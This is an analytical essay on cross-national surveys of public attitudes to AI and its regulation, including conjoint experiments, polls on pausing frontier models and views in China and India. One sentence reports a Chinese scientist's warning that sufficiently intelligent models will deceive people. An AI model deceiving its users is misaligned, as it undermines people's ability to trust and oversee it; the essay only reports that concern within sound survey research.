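An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) argues that outsiders misread this enthusiasm, because in China optimism and fear can look the same. It starts with the 1990s reform of state-owned companies, whose official slogan was "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999 more than 24 million people had lost jobs in the state sector, mostly in the industrial north-east. In one district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. As well as wages, their employers had provided housing, medical care, schools and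 pensions.

Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. People attributed the difference to individual effort and looked down on those who had fallen behind. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this attitude a "last bus" mentality, meaning the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will miss everything. People once saw learning English as that opportunity, and later learning to code. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses in AI. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite the state's repeated warnings about its security.

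On this account, a person who expects AI to take jobs has a strong reason to adopt it quickly. The essay cites a survey in which 95% of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. It also argues that the usual survey questions can't show whether people are delighted or resigned. Someone who says they "trust" AI may mean that they believe its answers, or that they expect it to bring opportunities they must not miss.

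### Weighing the explanations

S&P Global's survey gives the essay some support, since Chinese people aged 55 and over were much more likely than older Americans to think AI could eliminate their own job. Someone aged 55 in 2026 was about 27 when the layoffs peaked. The essay is less convincing on the polls. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people who are excited can also say they are nervous, and fewer than half of Chinese respondents said AI products made them nervous. They might still fear being left behind, but that is more a fear of other people's progress than of the products. The layoffs also can't explain why respondents in Indonesia or Nigeria, which did not go through them, are similarly positive about AI.

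The experience of economic growth explains those countries better. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 km of it in 2025, and many people there moved straight from cash to paying by phone. Gillespie and colleagues, like Anthropic, suggest that people in emerging economies see AI as a way to get ahead. But growth in China came with the layoffs, and the two experiences may have left the same person both hopeful and anxious.

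State messaging is another possible explanation. Officials present new technology as a historical necessity, and schools teach that China suffered foreign humiliation because it missed the industrial revolution. A leading state newspaper wrote in 2019 that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye". Wang suggests that the way government and industry leaders talk about AI may be one reason for the gap with America. But official messages do not always work. People queued for OpenClaw despite state warnings, and a state media remake of a 1999 pop song, with robots in place of Windows 98, did not become a hit. Survey experiments in mainland China have found that internet users can tell state propaganda from critical opinion, but also that reading criticism lowers their support for official policies. The state may therefore influence opinion on AI less by persuading people than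 by limiting the criticism they see.

Respondents are probably less cautious when answering questions about AI products than about the government. Criticising a chatbot carries little political risk, and the 49% who expected AI to replace jobs were willing to say something unwelcome. If Pew asked Chinese people whether they trusted China to regulate AI, caution could affect the result much more.

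Wang also suggests that China has deployed AI in ways people like. Ipsos found that 78% of people in China expected AI to reduce the time they need to get things done, compared with 56% worldwide. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 88% of Chinese respondents used AI at work, compared with 48% of Americans. Using AI may lead people to like it, but people who like AI also use it more, and some workers use it because their employer expects them to.

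Usefulness and growth probably explain most of the optimism, since they also fit other emerging economies, while the "last bus" argument best explains the hurry. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other in one survey. A pollster could do so by asking people whether they would want AI to develop more slowly if every country slowed down together. People who simply like AI would have little reason to agree, but those who fear being left behind might be relieved, and could turn out to support limits on frontier models, which ordinary questions about benefits and risks would not reveal.

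## From worry to support for regulation

People who trust AI, or trust their government to handle it, may see little need for new rules. People who worry about AI may not demand them either. They might instead stop using chatbots, warn relatives about cloned voices or conclude that nothing can be done. Researchers have to ask the same people about both worry and support for rules to learn whether one turns into the other. They learn more if they also make people choose between rules, since it is easy to agree that AI should be regulated.

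Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey that did all of this in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They questioned 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each country.

### Choosing between two proposals

Respondents first said, on seven-point scales, whether AI was an opportunity or a risk for society, how predictable its consequences were and how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. They then took part in a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure the effect of each feature. Every proposal had a purpose, an author and a level, and each of these came in two versions, which gives eight possible proposals. One pair looked like this:

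| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | government authorities | technology firms |
| Where it would regulate AI | national level | international level |

Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). A short introduction to each subject described its benefits and risks. The one on warfare, for example, mentioned battlefield advantages, arms races and the question of human responsibility. In total, the 14,239 respondents judged 256,302 proposals.

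A respondent who picks Proposal 1 may like its purpose, its author or the fact that it is national, and one choice is not enough to tell which. But over thousands of random pairs, safety proposals come from governments as often as from firms, and are national as often as international. If respondents still choose safety proposals more often, the purpose must be the reason.

### Fifty-six against forty-four

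Lundgren and Tallberg summarise the choices with marginal means. A feature's marginal mean is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Respondents always chose one proposal from each pair, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. The marginal mean was about 56% for proposals meant to strengthen safety and about 44% for those meant to strengthen innovation. The exact gap is 12.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than one point.

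The marginal mean counts proposals rather than people, and it understates how often respondents chose safety over innovation when the two were paired. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose. When both aimed at safety, respondents had to reject one of them, which pulls the marginal mean towards 50%. The other 57% of pairs set safety against innovation. If *p* is the share of those pairs in which respondents chose safety, then 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* ≈ 0.563, the marginal mean, so *p* ≈ 0.61.

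The other two features mattered much less. Respondents favoured rules written by governments over rules written by firms, and international rules over national ones, by about 2.9 points each. A proposal for international safety rules written by governments would win about 59% of the time against a randomly chosen alternative, while a proposal for national pro-innovation rules written by firms would win about 41% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the popular combination to the European Union's AI Act and the unpopular one to current American policy.

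People did not hold these preferences very firmly. On average, respondents rated proposals for safety about 4.7 out of 7 and proposals for innovation about 4.5, so most could accept either. They also chose the first proposal in each pair 56% of the time, so position mattered almost as much as purpose. This doesn't distort the comparison, because both purposes came first equally often, but it suggests that many people chose quickly.

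The preference for safety was nearly the same in all three subjects, at 12 points in the workplace, 12 in policing and 14 in warfare. The other preferences depended more on the subject. Respondents had no clear preference about whether governments or firms should write workplace rules, but leaned towards governments for policing and warfare. They preferred international rules most strongly for warfare, where the gap was 5 points.

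### Seven countries

The table shows the average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 5 means "somewhat agree". The other columns show gaps between marginal means in percentage points, and a negative number means respondents preferred the opposite. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Agree that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
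|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |

Lundgren and Tallberg describe support for regulation as strong everywhere. India's average falls just short of "somewhat agree", so "fairly broad" would describe support there better. South Africa's average is a little higher, but the two are too close to rank with much confidence.

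Chinese respondents agreed most that AI requires regulation and had the weakest preference for safety. People can want rules because they like order, expect the state to direct new industries or think clear rules help companies. Corvino and Li found that elite Chinese students were overwhelmingly optimistic about AI and still strongly favoured government regulation, with only 6% actively opposed. They note that optimists in other countries usually want less regulation. Strong support for "regulating AI" therefore doesn't show that a public is worried.

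India's safety preference is harder to interpret than China's. Lundgren and Tallberg call India's preference modest and describe only China's as not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but in their detailed results India's also misses the 5% threshold. Plausible values run from about zero to 3 points in China and from about zero to 6 points in India. Chinese respondents treated the two purposes almost alike, whereas Indians may have had a clear preference that the survey was too imprecise to detect.

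The imprecision comes from weighting. Only 5% of the Indian sample, about 107 people, had little schooling, so Dynata, the company that ran the online panels, had to weight their answers heavily. The most heavily weighted Indian respondent counted as much as 17 average ones. By a standard approximation, the design effect is 1 plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, which for India is 1 + 2.39² ≈ 6.7. The 2,060 Indian interviews are about as informative as a simple random sample of 307. In China, where the weights hardly vary, the 2,036 interviews are equivalent to a simple random sample of about 1,900. Without weights, the safety preference becomes statistically significant in both countries, but the Indian result then describes a sample in which 58% had higher education.

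Careless answers also affect the Indian results. One question asked about news sources but told respondents, in the middle of a long paragraph, to ignore it and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". In India 53% failed this check, more than anywhere else, compared with 29% in South Africa. People who click at random choose safety and innovation equally often, which shrinks the gap between the two. If every Indian respondent who failed had clicked at random, the gap among the rest would be about 3.0 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 6 points. The same correction would raise Brazil's gap to about 16, so India would still be well behind. The true correction is probably much smaller, because Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences when they kept just the 8,631 people who passed.

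Random clicking could also lower India's average support for regulation. Random answers on a scale of 1 to 7 average 4, with a standard deviation of 2. Indian answers had a standard deviation of 1.97, compared with 1.00 for Chinese answers. Real disagreement among Indians could produce the same spread, as it probably did in South Africa, where the spread was nearly as wide but most people passed the check.

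### Explaining the differences

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth because both countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of economic development. Neither condition is enough alone, since Britain, Germany and the United States have large AI industries and the strongest safety preferences, and South Africa is in the same World Bank income group as China but has safety preferences close to those of the United States. The explanation fits China and India, the two countries it was meant to explain, but the fear of missing the "last bus" might explain China equally well.

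They also suggest that people turn to companies where the state seems less able to govern a complex technology. Brazilians leaned slightly towards rules written by firms, and only 36% told Pew that they trusted Brazil to regulate AI. India fits less well, because nine in ten Indians told Pew they trusted India to regulate AI, yet Indians in the experiment had no clear preference between government and firms. Pew didn't offer firms as an alternative, however, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people generally had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, especially in India and South Africa. Many Indians may therefore find either acceptable.

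The only feature that clearly influenced Indian choices was whether the rules were national or international. Indians preferred international rules by 5.4 points and South Africans by 7.0, both more than Britons or Germans. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans were indifferent. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this to competition, since the two leading AI powers have the most to lose from rules written jointly with others. People in countries that mostly import their AI have less reason to object.

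### What worried people chose

Before collecting data, Lundgren and Tallberg publicly registered a prediction that worried people would prefer safety more strongly. To test this, they compared respondents who called AI more of a risk with those who called it more of an opportunity, leaving out the people in the middle. Those who saw a risk preferred safety over innovation by a substantially larger margin. The margin was also larger among people who found AI's consequences unpredictable and those who expected AI to affect them badly at work, through policing or in war.

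Worry was also associated with stronger support for regulation in general. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale than those who saw it as an opportunity, after controlling for age, education, income, country and several attitudes. High education was associated with a similar difference (0.66 points), as were high income (0.62) and being over 65 (0.60). Knowing more about AI was associated with a smaller one (0.26).

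Respondents who called AI neither a risk nor an opportunity supported regulation least, 0.21 points below those who saw an opportunity. People with no strong view of AI may have no strong view of rules for it either. This helps explain why the simple correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation is only 0.11. Perceived risk alone therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in support. Support correlated more strongly, at 0.23, with willingness to cooperate with other countries even at some cost to national sovereignty.

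People who found AI unpredictable preferred safety more strongly but were, if anything, slightly less likely to say that AI requires regulation (correlation −0.07). Perhaps some of them doubted that rules could work on an unpredictable technology. Worry seems more closely related to which rules people want than to whether they want rules at all.

### Why the link doesn't show cause

Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals, so they can say that a safety purpose caused people to choose a proposal more often. They could not randomise worry, and the people who saw AI as a risk already differed from the others in many ways, any of which might explain their choices.

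Distrust of technology companies is one possible reason people both see AI as a risk and support safety rules. People who saw AI as a risk tended to have less confidence in these companies, with a correlation of −0.37, which is much stronger than the link between seeing AI as a risk and supporting regulation. If long-standing distrust explains both views, new fears about AI would not change support for regulation.

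Some of the link may come from differences between countries rather than between worried and hopeful people within each country. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and had almost no preference for safety. When researchers pool all seven countries, the group that sees an opportunity contains more Chinese respondents than the group that sees a risk.

Careless answers could have a similar effect. The risk scale began with "Always an opportunity", so respondents who clicked the top option without reading joined the hopeful group. Their later choices between proposals would be close to random, which would make hopeful people seem indifferent to safety. Lundgren and Tallberg checked attentive respondents' results by subject and by country, but not for this comparison.

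The questions also overlap. Someone who has just called AI an opportunity is likely to favour a proposal to "strengthen technological innovation", and someone who has just called it a risk will prefer protection "against AI harms". Both may only be staying consistent with their earlier answer. Worry probably has some influence on support for regulation, but the survey cannot show how much support for safety rules would grow if more people in India or Brazil became worried.

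### Experiments that change the harm

Researchers can get closer to an answer by varying the harm. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a survey that did this with 932 people in Germany, the UK, Chile, China and India. The survey took place in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and called AI systems "algorithms". Each respondent saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair should be prohibited. The descriptions varied at random in seven respects, including whether the algorithm put people like the respondent out of work, created jobs, discriminated or took personal data without consent.

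The table shows how many percentage points each trait added to the probability that respondents would ban an algorithm. The comparison is with a harmless version or, for new jobs, with a version that created none. An asterisk again marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| Country | High risk of unemployment | New jobs | Data taken without consent | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
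| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3* | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9* | +4* |
| India | +7 | −7* | +8 | +2* |

The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk. The experiment assigned harms to algorithms at random, so these differences are causal effects. Telling people that an algorithm threatened their jobs made them more likely to ban it in all five countries. Privacy violations also had a clear effect in India, though a much smaller one than in Germany. Discrimination had little effect on Indian or Chinese respondents.

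Ehret suggests that people in richer countries give more weight to ethical concerns, while economic concerns matter everywhere. When an algorithm was intrusive, discriminatory and impossible to understand, Germans wanted it banned more often than average, even if it created jobs and threatened none. The pattern was weaker in India, China and Chile. The study covered 932 people in five countries, an average of fewer than 200 each, which is too few for firm conclusions about countries. The Indian respondents were also mostly young, urban, educated men, who may have had little experience of discrimination.

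The design also forced respondents to ban one algorithm from every pair, so the results show which harms make a ban more likely but not how many people want bans. The study presented the harms as facts, whereas most people who worry about AI are uncertain about what it will do to them.

An experiment that presented people with arguments rather than harms was less encouraging for supporters of regulation. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo surveyed large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, the UK and the US between April and August 2024. They tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and ways to control it without the government, covering data privacy, misinformation, security, discrimination and the replacement of workers. All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation in most of the countries, which is some evidence that raising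 people's concern also raises their support for rules. But on most topics, mentioning the costs of regulation reduced support more than any other argument changed it.

Gallego and Kuo's results suggest that people will listen when companies that oppose a rule talk about lost jobs, slower growth and foreign competitors. A survey that asks only about dangers measures opinion before people have heard these arguments. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment included a mild form of them, because respondents read a reminder of possible gains in productivity and growth before every pair on the workplace.

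### When the worry and the rule do not match

People also do not necessarily want rules on the subject that worries them most. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults in the same six countries between June and August 2024 for *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, so their evidence may overlap with Gallego and Kuo's. Respondents rated seven risks and ranked their top three. The most common top concerns were autonomous weapons that kill civilians and the loss of jobs or wages.

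The same respondents then compared proposals for global agreements on AI, which varied in how many countries took part, who wrote them, how they would be enforced and what they covered. People preferred agreements that had many members, were led by the United Nations and included some way of enforcing them. Agreements that protected user data attracted the most support, ahead of those on weapons and jobs.

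Gallego and colleagues cannot yet explain the mismatch, but suggest that people may think rules on data are more likely to work. Someone in India who fears losing work to AI may doubt that any treaty could prevent it, but believe that a law could stop a company from selling phone numbers. If so, support for a rule depends on both how much people fear the harm and whether they think the rule would help. People may also be familiar with data protection from existing laws, whereas a treaty on weapons is hard to picture.

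Worry can also lead people to avoid AI. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* reports three survey experiments in which researchers described different risks of generative AI to Chinese internet users. The risk of losing personal property reduced acceptance of the technology most, followed by harm to social welfare, then a conflict between technology and ethics. This suggests that a financial loss like those of India's fraud victims weighs more heavily than an abstract danger. However, the researchers measured willingness to accept the technology, and people who refuse to use a chatbot may not care how the state regulates it.

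### Where the studies disagree

In most of the studies, people who see AI as riskier want more restrictions. In the United States, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that both perceived risk and trust in government predict support for slowing down or banning advanced AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear relationship between trust in government and general support for regulation, although people with more trust preferred rules written by governments. Americans who trust their government may be more willing to let it ban something but no more likely to say that AI requires regulation.

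Findings on political views conflict more clearly. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences. In Germany, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a nationally representative 2023 survey to build a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers depend on which others. In it, support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. The two studies may have measured politics differently. Lundgren and Tallberg placed people on a left–right scale by asking about income equality, public ownership and individual responsibility, which may miss party loyalty or attitudes to the government.

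The German finding about adequate policy may help explain attitudes in India, where Gillespie and colleagues found that people are more likely than those in richer countries to consider existing safeguards adequate. The same amount of worry might therefore produce less demand for rules in India than in Britain. To test this, a single survey would need to ask people in both countries about their fears and their views of existing and new laws.

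Survey results also conflict on whether Brazilians and South Africans want governments or companies in charge. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025. *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that respondents in all six countries opposed letting technology companies develop AI without government restrictions and wanted the government to decide when AI is safe. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment eight months later, Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms, and South Africans had no clear preference.

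The two results can both be true because AlgoSoc asked people whether they agreed with statements, while Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose. A person may agree that the government should judge safety and also think that engineers should write the rules. AlgoSoc also found that many respondents were ambivalent, and that people wanted only high-risk AI systems regulated.

AlgoSoc's survey also shows that people may want different things when they ask for rules. When asked to choose three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect, people in every country chose human rights most often. Economic well-being came second in Brazil, South Africa, Japan and the United States, while national security came second in Denmark and the Netherlands. Technological innovation was also a common choice in South Africa, Japan and the United States, so some respondents would count a law that helps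 AI companies grow as a form of protection.

### Who answered, and about what

Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents all came from online panels, which have the same shortcomings as other online samples in India. The 1,632 respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs had a safety preference about 8.5 points weaker than people with none of these advantages, and a stronger preference for government rules. If the same holds in India, a panel in which nearly half the members have high incomes may understate how much ordinary Indians want safety. The weighted and unweighted results do not differ enough to settle the question.

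The experiment also left out the harms that Indians talk about most. It covered the workplace, policing and warfare, and deepfakes appeared only as the right answer in a short quiz about AI. Someone who lost his savings to a voice-cloning scam may want rules on impersonation but have no opinion on military drones. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about risk without asking which risk people had in mind, so their results don't show whether those who feared fraud were the ones who preferred safety.

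There is little other research to fill the gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. About 28% dealt with the United States, 8% with China and under 6% (around 14 publications) with India. Only one in eight used survey experiments. Almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks.

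Lundgren and Tallberg asked nothing about frontier models either. A respondent who chose "people's safety against AI harms" may have been thinking of a hiring program, a police camera or a drone, none of which requires a frontier model. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that 78% of Americans rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, but its survey covered only the United States.

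## From general regulation to oversight of frontier models

Pollsters have rarely asked people outside Europe and North America whether governments should test the most capable AI models before release, or be able to halt their training. The broadest attempt was in October 2023, when the polling company Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. Only Japan, Singapore and South Korea were outside the West, and all three are rich.

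### Extinction and testing in three Asian countries

Deltapoll asked people whether they agreed with a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published that May. The statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Agreement was highest in South Korea, at 56%, and lowest in Germany, at 40%, with Japan and Singapore in between. No more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least 31% of South Koreans and 47% of Germans took neither side.

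Respondents could agree with the statement without thinking extinction likely or accepting any particular rule and its drawbacks. South Korea was one of only three countries, with Singapore and Italy, where more people thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks than thought the reverse, so its high figure is weak evidence of alarm.

The gap between South Korea and Germany is also no larger than the gap between two American polls. In July 2023, 70% of the 1,001 American voters polled by the company YouGov agreed with the same statement. Deltapoll's American figure three months later was at most 56%, since South Korea's 56% was the highest in its poll. YouGov polled voters and Deltapoll polled adults, and the two may have offered different answers to choose from. Differences in method or timing therefore produced a gap of at least 14 points within one country.

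Deltapoll's questions about testing come closer to frontier-model oversight. Agreement that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Singapore and the UK. Support for a government-backed safety institute that would evaluate powerful AI was lower, ranging from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy. In Singapore it was therefore at least 11 points below support for independent experts, so some Singaporeans who want powerful AI tested apparently don't want the state to do it.

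More Japanese people saw AI as mainly risky than as mainly beneficial, yet support for both kinds of testing was lowest in Japan. Japanese respondents often choose the middle answer in surveys, which would lower all these figures. A majority still supported each proposal, and these are the clearest results on testing from any Asian public.

### What Chinese respondents said about a pause

Researchers in Beijing had surveyed people about powerful models six months earlier. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports an online questionnaire that 566 people in China answered within days of the open letter calling for a pause. About 92% already knew about very large AI models and many worked on AI, so the respondents were not typical of the public.

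The researchers first asked about the letter's proposal to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About 27% supported it, and another 6% wanted to pause research on all large models. About 31% opposed it, and 30% thought a pause would have no effect.

Most of the same people wanted developers to have legal duties, including most of those who opposed the pause. When asked whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, 90.8% of all respondents and 83% of those who opposed the pause said yes. Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause and 81% supported the mandatory framework.

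But a "framework" could be an outside test, a written policy or an ethics committee, so people who disagree about which it should be could all say yes. The question was also about models that already serve the public, so a company could train a dangerous model, keep it for its own use and never come under such a rule. The 90.8% therefore supported something closer to a product standard than to supervision of training.

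People who favoured a pause gave reasons ranging from unemployment and misuse to loss of control and the end of humanity. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance did not publish how many gave each reason, so we can't tell whether everyday or catastrophic worries mattered more. At least in this well-informed group, both kinds of worry led people to support a pause.

Corvino and Li asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities a similar question in April 2024. The 90.8% they quote in their article comes from the 2023 questionnaire, not from the students. The table compares both Chinese results with two American polls they cite.

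| Who answered | Date | For a pause (%) | Against a pause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 566 people in China, many working in AI | April 2023 | 33 | 31 |
| 1,028 students at two elite Chinese universities | April 2024 | 35 | 43 |
| American adults, polled by YouGov | 2023 | 58–61 | 19–23 |
| American adults, polled by Rethink Priorities | 2023 | 51 | 25 |

Differences between the questions probably widened the gap. The American pollsters told respondents that technology leaders had signed the open letter, which gave respondents a reason to agree. Corvino and Li asked students only whether they would support pausing the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months. By the time of their survey, the letter was a year old and chatbots had become familiar.

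Among the students, 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. Yet the students overall ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, as the least likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% did not.

The students' low ranking of AI is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. Americans also put AI last when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked them a nearly identical question. When Corvino and Li asked which of AI's own risks was most concerning, existential risk came second in first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy (27%). A student can think nuclear war is more likely than AI to end humanity and still consider extinction among the worst things AI could cause.

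Students may also differ from the public around them. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the extinction statement in 2024, compared with the 70% of American voters a year earlier. If elite students elsewhere are similarly unworried, the Chinese figures reflect the views of elite students as much as those of China. To be paid, the Chinese students also gave their WeChat IDs, which identify them on China's main messaging app. That could have made them cautious in answering the question on government regulation, though probably less so on extinction.

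Some senior Chinese scientists are much more worried than these students. Andrew Yao, a leader of the AI safety institute China set up in June 2025, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and has called for attention to existential risks. His remarks appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, so it has an interest in finding such statements. The statements are real, but they are evidence of scientists' views and only very weak evidence of what other Chinese people think.

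### India, Africa and Latin America since 2025

Newer polls cover countries that Deltapoll left out, but none includes questions about testing, incident reports or halts as direct as Deltapoll's in 2023. *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) reports an online Ipsos survey of 13,515 internet users in 16 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, conducted in February and March 2025.

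Respondents said how much they trusted AI in general, and then how much they trusted three kinds of AI: narrow AI (which does one specific task), artificial general intelligence, and artificial superintelligence (which surpasses people on generally all tasks). Across the 16 countries, 52% trusted AI overall, 51% trusted narrow AI, 46% trusted artificial general intelligence and 40% trusted artificial superintelligence.

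In a magazine article about the survey, Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025, *Ipsos Global Survey*) argue that the last two terms bring to mind machines beyond human control. They may be right, but people might also trust a translation tool they use every day more than a machine nobody has built. Even so, four in ten said they would trust superintelligence. Those who distrust it could want a ban, inspections or just the option not to use it.

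In the same survey, 31% of respondents expected AI to increase people's control over their own lives, 31% expected it to reduce that control and 39% expected no effect. A pollster who reported only that three in ten people feared AI would reduce human control would be accurate, although few of the respondents may have been thinking of a system that resists its operators.

Support for more regulation was high everywhere. In the whole sample, 82% agreed that their government needed to do more to regulate AI. Agreement was highest in Africa, which here means Kenya and South Africa, with 1,002 respondents between them. There, 86% agreed and 51% agreed strongly, compared with about 35% who agreed strongly in every other region. African respondents wanted more rules even though they were also the most trusting, with 76% saying they trusted AI. This complicates the impression from the Melbourne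 and KPMG survey that people in emerging economies are fairly content with existing safeguards. But it is easy to agree that the government should "do more", and the statement did not mention any particular developer or model.

Other polls on catastrophic risk cover weapons. Ipsos (2023) asked people in 30 countries about the threat from autonomous weapons that use AI, such as drones and robots. Indonesians were the most likely to see a threat, at 81%, followed by Mexicans at 77%. Brazil and South Africa were both at 72% and the United States at 70%. India came last at 54%. A drone that picks its own targets does act without a person's approval, but a commander has chosen to launch it, so the danger would be addressed by limits on armies rather than by testing chatbots before release.

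In 2024, Gallego and colleagues asked people in six countries to rank seven dangers, including existential risk, described as "catastrophic outcomes". It got fewer first-place rankings than autonomous weapons, job losses or misinformation. Indians and Japanese seem to have chosen it less often than Americans or Britons.

The experiment on global agreements included no proposal about the most capable models, so respondents who feared catastrophic outcomes had no proposal that addressed their concern. Respondents in all six countries preferred the United Nations as leader. This is useful evidence about who people want to run an international body, but it does not show whether they would let that body limit training.

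The most recent Indian data are about applications of AI. Ipsos (2026) found that affluent Indian internet users were comfortable with AI in healthcare, financial services and the workplace, and more cautious about AI that writes news or influences politics and public opinion. The 45% of city dwellers who told Forrester that AI was a serious threat to society did not have to say which AI they meant. Public First's 2026 poll in 15 countries, reported by GZERO Media, did find that loss of control was a common fear, but people can fear it without having an opinion on how to prevent it.

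Western pollsters often ask about slowing AI down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which wrote the original pause letter, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe.

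Support is lower when a question mentions AI's benefits. Politico polled Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States in September 2026, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az. Between 45% and 51% wanted to slow AI down to reduce its risks, while 31% to 40% preferred to build more powerful models for the good they could do. In the same poll, 55% to 65% rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as at least moderate, so some of them did not choose to slow AI down.

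Stanford HAI's annual chapter on public opinion draws on surveys in more than 30 countries, but its data on attitudes to regulation are mainly American. Nobody appears to have published a national poll asking Indians, Nigerians or Brazilians whether they want frontier models tested before release, or training halted in an emergency. American figures are a poor substitute, because support for a pause was at least 16 points higher in the American polls than in the Chinese ones.

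Fear of powerful AI might not make people want restraint. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan, in January 2026. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, from advising a human officer to using lethal force with no human involved. People who saw greater risks in AI, including existential threat and loss of control, supported military AI more, although the researchers had predicted they would support it less.

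People who think AI is dangerous may expect rival countries to use it and want their own country to have it too. Or people who rate the risks highly may regard AI as important and rate everything about it highly. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Lethal force without human control was the least popular use in all nine countries, so people did care about control in that case. But a government that wanted to build frontier models quickly could appeal to the same fears as one that wanted to limit them.

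### Harms and the rules that would prevent them

Since polls don't settle the question, another approach is to identify who could prevent each harm people name. Worry about a harm is a reason for frontier-model oversight if the remedy requires the developer of a frontier model to do something, but not if it requires only a bank or a platform to act.

| Harm | Remedies aimed at platforms, banks, phone companies and fraudsters | Remedies aimed at developers | Does frontier-model oversight help? |
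|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Caller checks, payment delays, bank refunds, arrests | Consent checks in voice generators, misuse testing | Only if the voice tool comes from a frontier developer |
| Fake intimate images | Takedown, arrests | Blocks on undressing real people, misuse testing | Sometimes, but smaller models can make the images |
| Fake video of a politician or celebrity | Labels, takedown | Marks built into AI output | Sometimes, for the same reason |
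| Wrong advice that someone acts on | Warnings and complaint procedures in the app | Accuracy tests, incident reports | Yes, if the app runs on a frontier model |
| Job loss | Retraining and income support from employers or the state | A halt or slowdown | Only if it slows the spread of new abilities |
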